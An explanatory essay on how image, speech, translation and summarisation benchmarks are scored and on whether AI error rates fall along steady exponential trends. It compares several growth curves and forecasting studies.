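# Yearly accuracy gains on image, speech, translation and summarisation benchmarks: are they steady exponential trends, and what would follow if they were?

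## The benchmarks and how they are scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have for decades measured progress by running each new system on the same test and comparing its score with earlier ones. Four tasks have long series of such scores: naming the object in a photograph, transcribing speech, translating between languages, and summarising documents. Some observers think the yearly gains follow a steady exponential trend, with the same proportional change every year. If they are right, the next few years' scores can be calculated from recent ones by multiplication.

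Accuracy can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. A system that gets 90% of test items right, and whose accuracy grows by a twentieth each year, would reach 94.5% after one year, 99.2% after two and 104.2% after three. The error rate, the share of items a system gets wrong, can keep halving from 10% to 5% to 2.5% without ever reaching zero, so the claim worth testing is that errors shrink exponentially. The answer depends partly on what each field counts as an error. For photographs, the error rate is the share of wrong answers. For speech, it is a ratio that can exceed 100%. The usual scores for translation and summarisation don't count right and wrong answers.

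### Benchmarks, test sets and records

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems over time. The best-known one for photographs is the ImageNet challenge, which its organisers describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). They publish more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 object categories, and teams train their systems on these. They also publish a separate test set but keep its labels secret. Each team runs its system on the test photographs and sends the guesses to a server, which calculates the score.

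Holding back the labels matters because a team that had them could adjust its system to fit those particular answers, and the score would then be a poor measure of how the system handles new photographs. The size of the test set matters too. ImageNet's has 100,000 photographs, so a gain of one percentage point means 1,000 more classified correctly, and even a tenth of a point means 100.

A record, also called the state of the art, is the best score reported on a benchmark up to a given date. It can only improve or stay the same. Successive records often come from different teams with quite different systems, so a curve of records shows the progress of a field rather than of any single system.

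Record accuracies also depend on whether systems may learn from extra training data. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists two ImageNet records for 2022, 91.0% with extra training data and 88.5% without. Both use the same photographs and scoring rule, so a trend line that switches from the second kind of record to the first gains 2.5 points that don't reflect change over time. The ImageNet challenge's organisers faced the same problem and in 2014 split the competition into separate tracks for the two kinds of entry.

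### Photographs: top-1 and top-5

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the system's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if any of the system's top five guesses matches.

Systems are allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one label. Marking every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture that contains both a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A system that answers "apple" isn't really wrong, and it cannot determine which fruit the labeller chose. With five guesses, it can name both.

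In symbols, let image $i$ have the label $C_i$ and let the system's guesses be $c_{i1}$ to $c_{i5}$. Set $d_{ij}$ to 0 if guess $j$ equals the label and to 1 if it does not. Over $N$ test images, the top-5 error rate is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j d_{ij}$$

The minimum is 0 if any of the five guesses is right, so each image adds either 0 or 1 to the sum. Top-1 error uses the same formula with only the first guess. For either measure, accuracy is 100% minus the error rate.

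The organisers also tried a third measure, which penalised a system less for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the challenge used top-5 alone. The measures are still not interchangeable for calculating a rate of improvement. Top-5 error can never be higher than top-1 error and is usually much lower. The two can also change separately. If a system moves the right answer from seventh place on its list to third, its top-5 score improves and its top-1 score stays the same. The AI Index plots top-1, and a series that starts with one measure and ends with the other can't be used as a trend.

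### Speech: word error rate

A transcript has no fixed list of answers to choose from, so speech researchers count words. They start from a reference transcript that a person has made with care. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript against it and finds the smallest number of single-word changes that would turn one into the other. There are three kinds of change: a substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word that nobody spoke. With $N$ words in the reference transcript,

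$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says, "The meeting will start at nine on Tuesday morning in the small hall behind the old library on Mill Road." The system transcribes this as "The meeting will start at five on Tuesday morning in the small hall behind old library on Mill Road." It has substituted "five" for "nine" and deleted one "the". Two errors over the 20 spoken words give a word error rate of 10%.

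Both errors count equally towards the word error rate, though one sends people to the meeting four hours early and the other hardly matters. McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005) object to the measure partly for this reason in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*. They cite earlier work in which a system got better at understanding spoken language while its word error rate went up significantly, and several studies in which people could still search recordings well using transcripts with high error rates. So a falling word error rate is decent evidence that transcripts are getting closer to what people said, but weaker evidence that they are getting more useful.

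The other oddity is that the formula puts no upper limit on the number of insertions, while the denominator is fixed. If someone says "yes please" and the system writes "yet the police are", that makes two substitutions and two insertions over a reference of two words, or a word error rate of 200%. McCowan and colleagues note that the corresponding "accuracy", one minus the word error rate, is then negative. They also describe a transcript that contains every spoken word correctly plus an equal number of invented ones, which has a word error rate of 100% and an accuracy of zero.

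This matters little at low error rates, because there can be few insertions. It matters more for difficult audio and for some of the next section's methods for comparing two scores, which assume that scores stay between 0 and 100%. Scorers also tidy both transcripts before counting errors. They may remove "um", or treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same. A team that tidies more gets a lower error rate on the same recording.

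### Translation and summaries: BLEU and ROUGE

A sentence can be translated well in many ways, so a test set cannot contain the one right answer. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Machine Translation* (2026), the most accurate way to judge a translation is to have people rate its adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally). That is slow and expensive, and the raters often disagree. Researchers therefore rely on automatic scores instead, and for a long time the usual one was BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy).

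BLEU measures how much of a machine's translation also appears in a human reference translation. It calculates the fraction of single words in the machine's output that occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four consecutive words. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in the reference. Suppose the reference is "She closed the door and went quietly upstairs to bed." One machine produces "She shut the door and went quietly up to bed", and another produces "She closed the door and went quietly upstairs to eat." The second scores higher because it shares more words and runs with the reference, even though the first is closer in meaning.

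| Matching runs | "She shut … up to bed" | "She closed … to eat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| single words | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| two words | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| three words | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| four words | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 47 | 88 |

The score in the last row is the geometric mean of the four fractions (the fourth root of their product), times 100. The second translation gets 88 even though it wrongly says the woman goes upstairs for a meal, while the first, which is perfectly good, gets 47.

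Scoring a single sentence exaggerates the problem, because BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set. Some test sets also have several reference translations, which gives a synonym like "shut" more chances to match. Even so, long runs rarely match. In a worked example in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research*, the fractions that match are 0.83 for single words, 0.59 for pairs, 0.31 for triples and 0.2 for runs of four, which average out to about 42 on the same scale.

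BLEU also multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, because a machine could otherwise score well by printing only the few words most likely to match the reference. If the machine's output has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, the penalty is 1 when $c$ is larger than $r$ and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise. The output "the door and went" matches the reference above perfectly at every phrase length, but it has only four words and the reference has ten, so the penalty is $e^{-1.5}$ and the BLEU score falls from 100 to 22.

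ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, also measures overlap with a human reference, but it was originally the share of the reference that appears in the machine's summary, rather than the reverse. If the reference is "The council voted to close the city pool in winter" and the machine writes "The council closes the city pool in December", six of the ten reference words appear in the machine's version ("the" twice, "council", "city", "pool", "in"), so ROUGE-1, which counts single words, is 60. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and four of the nine reference pairs appear, so it is 44.

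Those figures depend on settings. Many researchers report a blend of that fraction and the fraction of the machine's words that occur in the reference, which raises the ROUGE-1 score here from 60 to 67. Some scoring programs strip word endings first, so that "closes" matches "close", and the two scores then rise to 70 and 78. One pair of sentences can therefore have four ROUGE-1 scores, and papers do not always state which settings they used. None of the four would show that a summary is false. For example, "The council voted to open the city pool in winter" shares nine of its ten words with the reference.

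Subtracting a BLEU or ROUGE score from 100 does not give an error rate. A second professional translator working from the same source would also score well below 100 against the first one's version, just by choosing other words. A claim that the "error" in translation halves at regular intervals therefore has no clear meaning when the score is BLEU.

Jurafsky and Martin warn that overlap scores do poorly at comparing very different kinds of systems and work best for checking changes to a single one. This weakens comparisons over long periods, because a series of translation records almost inevitably includes very different kinds of systems. Jurafsky and Martin add that BLEU is sensitive to how a program splits text into words, so two scores are comparable only if both teams split it the same way.

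Newer measures allow looser matches. chrF compares short runs of characters instead of words, so "closing" gets partial credit against "closed". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and compares those lists. COMET is a model trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a translation, and its scores correlate highly with human judgement. These measures approximate human judgement better than the older ones, but each has its own scale, so when a field changes its measure, its new scores can't be compared directly with its old ones.

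### Human baselines

Scores often come with a human baseline, the score of one or more people on the same test. The baseline gives readers some idea of whether an error rate of 5% is good, but it can come from very few people.

The human error rate for ImageNet comes from two people. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and the person chose five categories. The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 from the test set with a top-5 error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 challenge, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category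 was on the list.

The first annotator beat the machine and the second lost to it by about six points, and the main difference seems to have been practice. Sampling error is roughly one point either way on the first annotator's figure and four on the second's. The researchers also calculated a combined score on 204 images that both people had labelled, counting an image as correct if at least one of them got it right. This "optimistic" human had an error rate of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. "Human level" on this benchmark is therefore 12%, 5.1% or 2.4% error, depending on the baseline, and the date at which machines passed it depends on the same choice. A few of the remaining errors come from wrong labels rather than from the people or the machine, which matters more as scores near the ceiling.

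Human performance at transcription depends just as much on circumstances. *ASR Metrics*, a slide from the speech evaluations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a word error rate of 10.3% for the human-made closed captions in one broadcast collection, measured against the reference transcripts. Much of that error may come from captioners condensing what they heard rather than mishearing it, but a system with a 9% error rate on those recordings would still have beaten a human baseline.

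## Ways to calculate a yearly rate of improvement

There are five common ways to calculate a yearly rate of improvement from two scores in different years. They differ in what they subtract or divide, so the same two scores can look like slow progress under one method and fast progress under another. In 2017 one writer announced a slowdown in image recognition, then withdrew the claim after she changed the scale of her graph.

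ImageNet can illustrate all five methods. According to the 2023 AI Index, the top-1 accuracy record was 91.0% in 2022, which was 0.1 percentage points higher than in 2021 and 27.7 points higher than a decade earlier. The record was therefore 63.3% in 2012 and 90.9% in 2021. The error rates were 36.7% in 2012, 9.1% in 2021 and 9.0% in 2022.

### Accuracy, errors and odds

In the formulas below, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the earlier and later accuracies, $e_0 = 1 - p_0$ and $e_1 = 1 - p_1$ are the corresponding error rates, and $T$ is the number of years between the two measurements.

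The percentage-point gain is the difference $p_1 - p_0$. Accuracy on ImageNet rose 27.7 points over the decade, an average of 2.8 a year, and 0.1 points in the last year. This measure is the easiest to picture, because each point stands for a fixed number of photographs. But the gain has to shrink as accuracy nears 100%, however fast the systems are improving.

The relative change in accuracy is $p_1/p_0 - 1$, which for the decade is 91.0/63.3 − 1, or 43.8%. The yearly average is $(p_1/p_0)^{1/T} - 1$, which takes a root instead of dividing by ten because each year's growth builds on the year before. This average is 3.7%, compared with 0.1% in the last year. People often call relative change "percent improvement", which is easy to confuse with percentage points.

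The relative error reduction is $1 - e_1/e_0$, the share of the earlier errors that systems no longer make. Over the decade it is 75.5%. The yearly average is

$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{e_1}{e_0}\right)^{1/T}$$

which gives 13.1%. Dividing 75.5% by ten is a tempting shortcut, but it gives 7.6%, and an error rate that fell by 7.6% a year from 36.7% would still be nearly 17% after ten years. In the last year the reduction was 1.1%.

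The halving time expresses the same information as a duration:

$$H = \frac{T \ln 2}{\ln(e_0/e_1)}$$

At the decade's average pace, ImageNet errors halved every 4.9 years. At the last year's pace they would take 63 years.

The log-odds of an accuracy $p$ are the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The best system in 2012 got 1.7 photographs right for each one it got wrong, and the best in 2022 got 10.1 right, so the log-odds rose from 0.55 to 2.31.

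| Measure | 2012 to 2022 | Yearly average | 2021 to 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage-point gain | 27.7 points | 2.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Relative change in accuracy | 43.8% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| Relative error reduction | 75.5% | 13.1% | 1.1% |
| Halving time of the error rate | | 4.9 years | 63 years |
| Change in log-odds | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

By every measure the last year was much slower than the average year. In percentage points it was 28 times slower, and in relative error reduction 12 times slower. So the choice of measure exaggerates this slowdown or plays it down, but doesn't create it. (The likely reason is saturation: Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) names ImageNet among the benchmarks whose top scores had stopped leaving much room.)

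The 63-year halving time is very uncertain because the gain of 0.1 points is rounded. The actual gain could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 points, which puts the halving time between about 42 and 125 years. The decade's figure is more reliable, though it also depends on which record is used as the end point. With the 88.5% record set without extra training data, errors fell by 11% a year and halved every six years.

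Log-odds and relative error reduction are close relatives. The change in log-odds splits exactly into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{e_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{e_0} = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + \ln\frac{e_0}{e_1}$$

For ImageNet, the gain in log-odds is the sum of 0.36 from growth in right answers and 1.41 from the fall in errors. Near 100% accuracy, the first part almost disappears, so log-odds and error reduction give nearly the same result. They differ more when systems are bad at a task. A system that goes from 1% to 2% accuracy doubles its right answers but removes only 1% of its errors. Its log-odds rise by 0.70, the same as for a system that goes from 98% to 99%.

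Relative change and log-odds don't make sense when a speech transcript's "accuracy" is zero or negative. Relative error reduction and halving time only need two positive error rates, so they are safer for transcription.

### Percent change across many benchmarks

The AI Index for 2023 charts improvement on 23 benchmarks, 14 of them for images or video and seven for language, as relative change since each benchmark's launch and within the last year. The median improvement was 42.4% since launch and 4% in the last year, when all but seven benchmarks improved by less than 5%. The editors take this as a sign of saturation. In a footnote, they warn against using the chart to compare benchmarks, "as each benchmark has different parameters."

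The warning should appear somewhere more prominent than a footnote. If the first system on a benchmark scored 80%, the relative improvement cannot exceed 25%, whereas if it scored 10%, the limit is 900%. Improvement since launch therefore depends heavily on the first system's score, and a median over 23 such figures mixes that effect with the speed of progress. The chart also puts ROUGE scores for summaries and normalised scores for video games next to plain accuracies, so the units differ.

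A small percent gain in accuracy can also correspond to a much larger percent cut in error. On MPII, a benchmark for locating people's joints in photographs, the 2022 record was 94.3%, 0.2 points above the 2020 record. Accuracy rose by 0.2% in relative terms, while the error rate fell by 3.4%.

VoxCeleb is a more extreme case. The AI Index files it under speech recognition, but its task is to recognise who is speaking, not what they say. A system decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and it can err by accepting a stranger or rejecting a match. Stricter settings make the first error rarer and the second more common, and the equal error rate is the rate at the setting where the two error rates are equal. The record equal error rate fell by 0.28 points in a year to 0.14%, so it was 0.42% before, and about two thirds of the errors went away. If the benchmark's creators had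 reported accuracy instead, the record would have moved from 99.58% to 99.86%, a relative change of 0.3%, and VoxCeleb would look like one of the most stagnant benchmarks.

This matters for anyone who averages over many benchmarks. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built an index of progress from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. If $X$ is a new score and $X^*$ the previous best, the improvement is

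$$Z = \frac{X}{X^*} - 1 \ \text{ for accuracies,} \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{X}{X^*} \ \text{ for error rates.}$$

The VoxCeleb result counts as 0.67 when the benchmark reports errors, but would count as 0.003, more than 200 times less, if it reported accuracy. It seems hard to defend a measure of progress that depends this much on which of two equivalent numbers a benchmark's creators chose to report.

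Douglas and Verstyuk then average the improvements on each date, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries. They scale the average by the number of improvements relative to the number of benchmarks that researchers had added in the past year, and compound the result from day to day. The index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, but this doesn't mean that errors halve over that time, because the index depends on how many benchmarks improve as well as how much they improve. New benchmarks can also keep the index rising after results on the old ones have stopped improving.

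### Was image recognition slowing down?

In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin published *Performance Trends in AI*, a survey of scores in games, images, speech, translation and other language tasks. Her plot of ImageNet accuracy showed a jump in 2012, when a deep neural network won the yearly competition, and then a levelling off. She concluded that improvements seemed to be flattening out as systems approached or passed human accuracy.

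She later added a note at the top of the post saying this was wrong, because accuracy gains have to shrink near the ceiling even when progress hasn't slowed. Suppose a field halves its error rate every year, starting from 40%. Accuracy goes from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so the yearly gains are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. On a graph of accuracy, progress appears to be slowing.

Constantin instead used the negative logarithm of the error rate, $-\ln e$, which rises by the same amount whenever errors fall by the same proportion. Halving the error adds 0.69, whether from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. On this scale the ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 rose in roughly a straight line, apart from the 2012 jump. In a follow-up in February, she graphed six more image benchmarks the same way. All of them rose over time, except possibly MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and she judged by eye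 that some were clearly linear.

Taking the logarithm of the error rate doesn't turn every benchmark's progress into a straight line. On MNIST, by Constantin's figures, the best error rate was 0.7% to 0.8% in 1998, fell to 0.4% within five years, and reached 0.21% within about twenty. The first halving took about five years and the second about fifteen, so progress slowed and a graph of $-\ln e$ flattens over time.

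Her correction was right about the argument and, for 2016, about ImageNet, but it doesn't settle what happened later. On her preferred scale, the AI Index records gained an average of 0.14 a year from 2012 to 2022, but only 0.011 in the last of those years. By 2022 there was much better evidence for her original sentence. The AI Index plots ImageNet in plain accuracy, so its line would have flattened even if gains on her scale had stayed steady. The same chapter plots face-recognition errors on a logarithmic axis, where a reader can tell an error rate of 0.06% from one of 0.2%.

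### Did ImageNet performance double every seven months?

Some sources exaggerate in the other direction. McCreary, in *AI Performance Improvement Exceeds Moore's Law*, a course page with a chart of ImageNet's top-5 error rate, states that AI performance "doubled every 7 months" from 2012 to 2023. He compares this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and concludes that AI improved 3.4 times faster. A companion page, *AI Performance Chart*, repeats the figure. Since the chart plots errors, "doubled" naturally means that the error rate halved.

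The best error rate on the ImageNet challenge can't have halved every seven months from 2012 to 2023. Those 132 months would contain almost 19 halvings, which would divide the error rate by about 475,000. Even if the best system of 2012 had got every photograph wrong, the best system of 2023 would be expected to make less than one mistake on the challenge's test set of 100,000 photographs.

A more realistic calculation starts from a top-5 error of 28%, about what the winner of the first ImageNet challenge managed in 2010. If the error had fallen to 0.9% by 2023, that would be a factor of 31, or just under five halvings in 13 years, which is one every 31 months. The answer isn't very sensitive to the end point, since an error of 0.1% in 2023 would still give a halving time of 19 months. At 31 months, errors halved more slowly than transistor counts doubled, so the page's title has the comparison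 backwards. The top-1 records in the table above give an even longer halving time, about 59 months.

(It is also unclear what anyone should learn from such a comparison. Transistors per chip and mistakes per photograph are different things, and a shorter doubling time for one doesn't make it "ahead" of the other.)

### One rate for a whole field

Each of these calculations covers a single benchmark. Economists who want to know which jobs AI will affect need one rate for each broad area, such as image recognition or speech.

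The best-known attempt used data from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) collected scores for *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* from papers and earlier compilations, including Constantin's. They grouped the scores by problem, such as image classification, and then by metric, with a date for each score. They stopped updating the collection after 2017.

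Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017), in *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, turned these scores into slopes for 16 categories of AI. Image recognition had eight metrics. They scaled each metric, calculated its progress "using a logarithmic function based on the error rate", and aggregated the results into one slope for the category. They don't print an equation or give the base of the logarithm. The simplest formula that fits their description is an average, over the $M$ metrics in a category, of the yearly rise in Constantin's measure:

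$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\ln e_m(t_0) - \ln e_m(t_1)}{t_1 - t_0}$$

Here $e_m(t)$ is the record error rate on metric $m$ at time $t$. With this definition, the slopes give yearly error reductions and halving times.

| Category | Slope | Yearly error reduction | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image recognition | 0.2300 | 21% | 3 years |
| Speech recognition | 0.0810 | 8% | 9 years |
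| Translation | 0.0091 | 0.9% | 76 years |

Only the slopes come from Felten and colleagues, and the other columns assume natural logarithms. With base-ten logarithms, image errors would halve every 1.3 years. In either base, progress was about three times as fast on images as on speech and 25 times as fast as on translation.

The translation figure deserves little weight, because the Foundation's data for it are BLEU scores (English into French, German and Romanian), which have no error rate to take the logarithm of. Constantin had already noticed a problem with BLEU in Google's 2016 neural translation system, which had unremarkable BLEU scores even though human raters judged its translations 60% to 87% better than before.

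Seven of the 16 categories, including video recognition and writing computer programs, have a slope of zero because Felten and colleagues assigned zero wherever the Foundation had little or no past data. The method therefore treats sparse or missing data as no progress. They then linked the slopes to the skills each occupation needs, which put airline pilots, physicists and surgeons among the most affected. They call the method imprecise, but other economists adopted it. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, which David Autor co-wrote, uses a later version as one of three measures of which tasks suit AI.

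Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, object that a straight trend line suits benchmarks badly, because scores jump at breakthroughs, and at different points on different tests. The slope of a line through a series with one big jump depends on how many years of little change the series includes. Their own measure ignores performance and counts research activity on each benchmark. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, also stopped using historical slopes. They wanted a forward-looking measure and weighted ten AI applications equally, so translation counts as much as image recognition.

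Log-odds have lasted better. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model by assuming that each benchmark score follows an S-curve. The formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Rearranged, this says that the log-odds of the score equal $\alpha(C - D)$. Each benchmark gets its own difficulty and slope, which is a direct answer to the AI Index's warning about "different parameters". The cost is an assumption that one number can describe a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also puts models on a single scale, concedes that this is false and defends it as a simplification whose results agree with expert judgement.

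The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more serious objection, that the choice of S-curve determines which improvements count as equal. Under the usual curve, going from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability and going from 27% to 88% is three, but other curves fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The objection doesn't apply to error rates themselves, since 5% is half of 10%, but it does apply to the claim that halving the error rate makes a system twice as good. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be nearly all that matters, while a system that proposes scientific ideas could be valuable with a success rate of a few percent.

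## What a steady exponential trend is and how to test for one

Any two error rates from different years give a yearly reduction and a halving time. A steady exponential trend is a stronger claim, because every pair of years has to give the same ones. If $E_0$ is the error rate in the starting year and $E(t)$ the error rate $t$ years later, then

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-kt}$$

with one constant $k$. Taking logarithms gives $\ln E(t) = \ln E_0 - kt$, so a graph of log error against the date is a straight line that drops by $k$ every year. A $k$ of 0.231, for example, means that errors fall by 20.6% a year and halve every three years. The MNIST records, which took much longer to halve the second time, don't fit any single $k$.

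No real series lies exactly on a line, so the definition must allow for chance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat a steady exponential as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant plus a random shock, and the next year starts from the resulting level, so the series has no tendency to return to its old line after a bad year. They tested this model on data for 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from an earlier date with only the data available then. The forecast errors for many technologies, at many horizons, followed one common distribution.

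On this definition the trend is steady only on average, and the average takes many years to measure accurately. Suppose errors halve every three years on average, but independent shocks of about 0.2 (roughly 20% of the error rate) push each year's result up or down. After ten years the estimate of $k$ has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.063, so the data would be compatible with a halving time of 2.4 or 4.1 years.

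### Five curves through two points

Suppose the record error on a benchmark is 20% in year 1 and 10% in year 4. An exponential passes through both points, but so do at least four other kinds of curve.

A straight-line decline removes the same number of percentage points every year, here 3.3, and reaches zero in year 7.

A power law has the form $E(t) = At^{-b}$. Each doubling of $t$ cuts the error by the same proportion, so each halving takes longer than the one before. With $A$ = 20% and $b$ = 0.5, the error is 20% in year 1, 10% in year 4, 5% in year 16 and 2.5% in year 64.

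An S-curve in accuracy is a steady rise in log-odds. The best system gets 4 items right per wrong one in year 1 and 9 in year 4, so on an S-curve this ratio grows by a factor of 2.25 every three years. The S-curve is almost the same as an exponential fall in errors when accuracy is high, but not when it is low. At these rates, a system that starts at 99% error would take 17 years to reach 50% on the S-curve and three years on the exponential.

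The record may also move in jumps. It could stay at 20% until somebody finds a better method in year 3, then drop to 10% and stay there until somebody finds another.

| Curve | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| S-curve in accuracy | 20% | 10% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Power law | 20% | 10% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Straight line | 20% | 10% | 0% | impossible |
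| Jumps | 20% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less |

The power law's predictions also depend on the starting date, and nothing about a benchmark determines the right one. If researchers had been working on the problem for ten years before year 1, the two scores belong to years 11 and 14, and the power law through them gives 5.7% and 3.6% in the last two columns instead of 7.6% and 6.3%, which is much closer to the exponential.

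A third score separates the curves well if it comes later than the two known scores, but helps less if it falls halfway between them. At the halfway point, the exponential gives 14.1%, the S-curve 14.3%, the straight line 15.0% and the power law 12.6%. On a test of 1,000 items, chance alone moves a score in this range by about 1.1 points. A test of 10,000 items would cut that to about 0.35 points, which is enough to tell the power law from the exponential but not the exponential from the S-curve.

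### S-curves with an unknown ceiling

Accuracy has a ceiling at 100%, or slightly below it if some labels are wrong. On scales without a known ceiling, S-curves are much harder to handle. The usual S-curve satisfies

$$y'(t) = k\left(1 - \frac{y(t)}{L}\right)y(t)$$

where $L$ is the ceiling. As long as $y$ is small compared with $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and $y$ grows exponentially at the rate $k$, whatever $L$ is. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, conclude that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling or the date when growth starts to slow. They also construct a family of curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling, so that even infinitely many perfect early measurements couldn't tell one ceiling from another.

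S-curves fitted to early data tend to level off too soon. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted S-curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point had passed.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. This "time horizon" has no upper limit, and METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 record-setting models and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, about five months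 before the release of the newest model in the data. They did this to show that the exponential forecast is fragile and that data alone can't rule out either curve, not to make a forecast of their own.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed turning point, had a time horizon of about three hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A curve that turned in June and passed near GPT-5 would therefore level off at six hours or less. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the same month as the paper.

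I would not treat that as a clean refutation, though.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. According to the same page, METR doesn't use an S-curve because, when only the left side of the curve exists, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

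Ge and colleagues also describe how an exponential can arise from multiplying several S-curves, one for each contributing technology, with turning points spread out over time. Early on, every component is growing and the product grows exponentially. Each time a component passes its turning point, the growth rate falls by that component's contribution, and after the last turning point the product levels off. A steady exponential therefore needs a new technology to replace each one that flattens. In their account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and then training models to reason step by step took over.

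### Judging a curve by its forecasts

A close fit to past data is weak evidence for any of these curves. For example, the best straight line through the logarithms of the errors from the table's pure power law, $20\%/\sqrt{t}$, over years 1 to 10 accounts for 91% of their variation ($R^2 = 0.91$). Many people would accept that as confirmation of an exponential, although the error rate falls by 29% in the first year and by 5% in the last. METR's exponential has an $R^2$ of 0.98, and Ge and colleagues could still fit an S-curve to the same models.

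Forecasts are a harder test. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used six formulas to forecast the later costs of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, from earlier data. One formula had cost falling exponentially over time. Another, Wright's law, had cost following a power law in cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Wright's law forecast best, with the exponential close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

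The exponential and Wright's law did about equally well because production itself grew exponentially. If cost falls as $e^{-mt}$ and cumulative production $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, then cost is proportional to $x^{-m/g}$, and both laws describe the same curve. The same ambiguity affects benchmarks. Errors that depend on the amount of research or computing will fall exponentially over time for as long as research or computing grows exponentially, and the two explanations only come apart when that growth changes. (Douglas and Verstyuk, who find roughly constant exponential growth over long periods in several measures of AI, also argue that the number of researchers matters.)

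Nagy and colleagues tested six smooth formulas, so they couldn't find out whether a formula with jumps would have done better. Sood, James and colleagues tested this in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), using 25 technologies in six markets, such as lighting, computer monitors and car batteries. Their model, Step And Wait, has flat stretches separated by steps. It estimates the size of the next step and the wait before it from each technology's history and from the other technologies. They hid the last five years of each series and forecast them. Step And Wait beat the traditional exponential and S-curve models, and the exponential didn't hold for every technology even within a single market.

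Their data are closer to benchmark records than Nagy's costs are, because they tracked the best product on the market each year, which can only stay the same or improve. Such a series consists of steps whatever the pattern of underlying progress, which somewhat favours a step model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of AI progress, using scales on which a steady rate appears as a straight line. The researchers fitted each curve to the first few data points, forecast the later ones, added one more point and repeated this. They ranked the curves by their errors up to six months ahead, then removed individual points to see whether the ranking changed.

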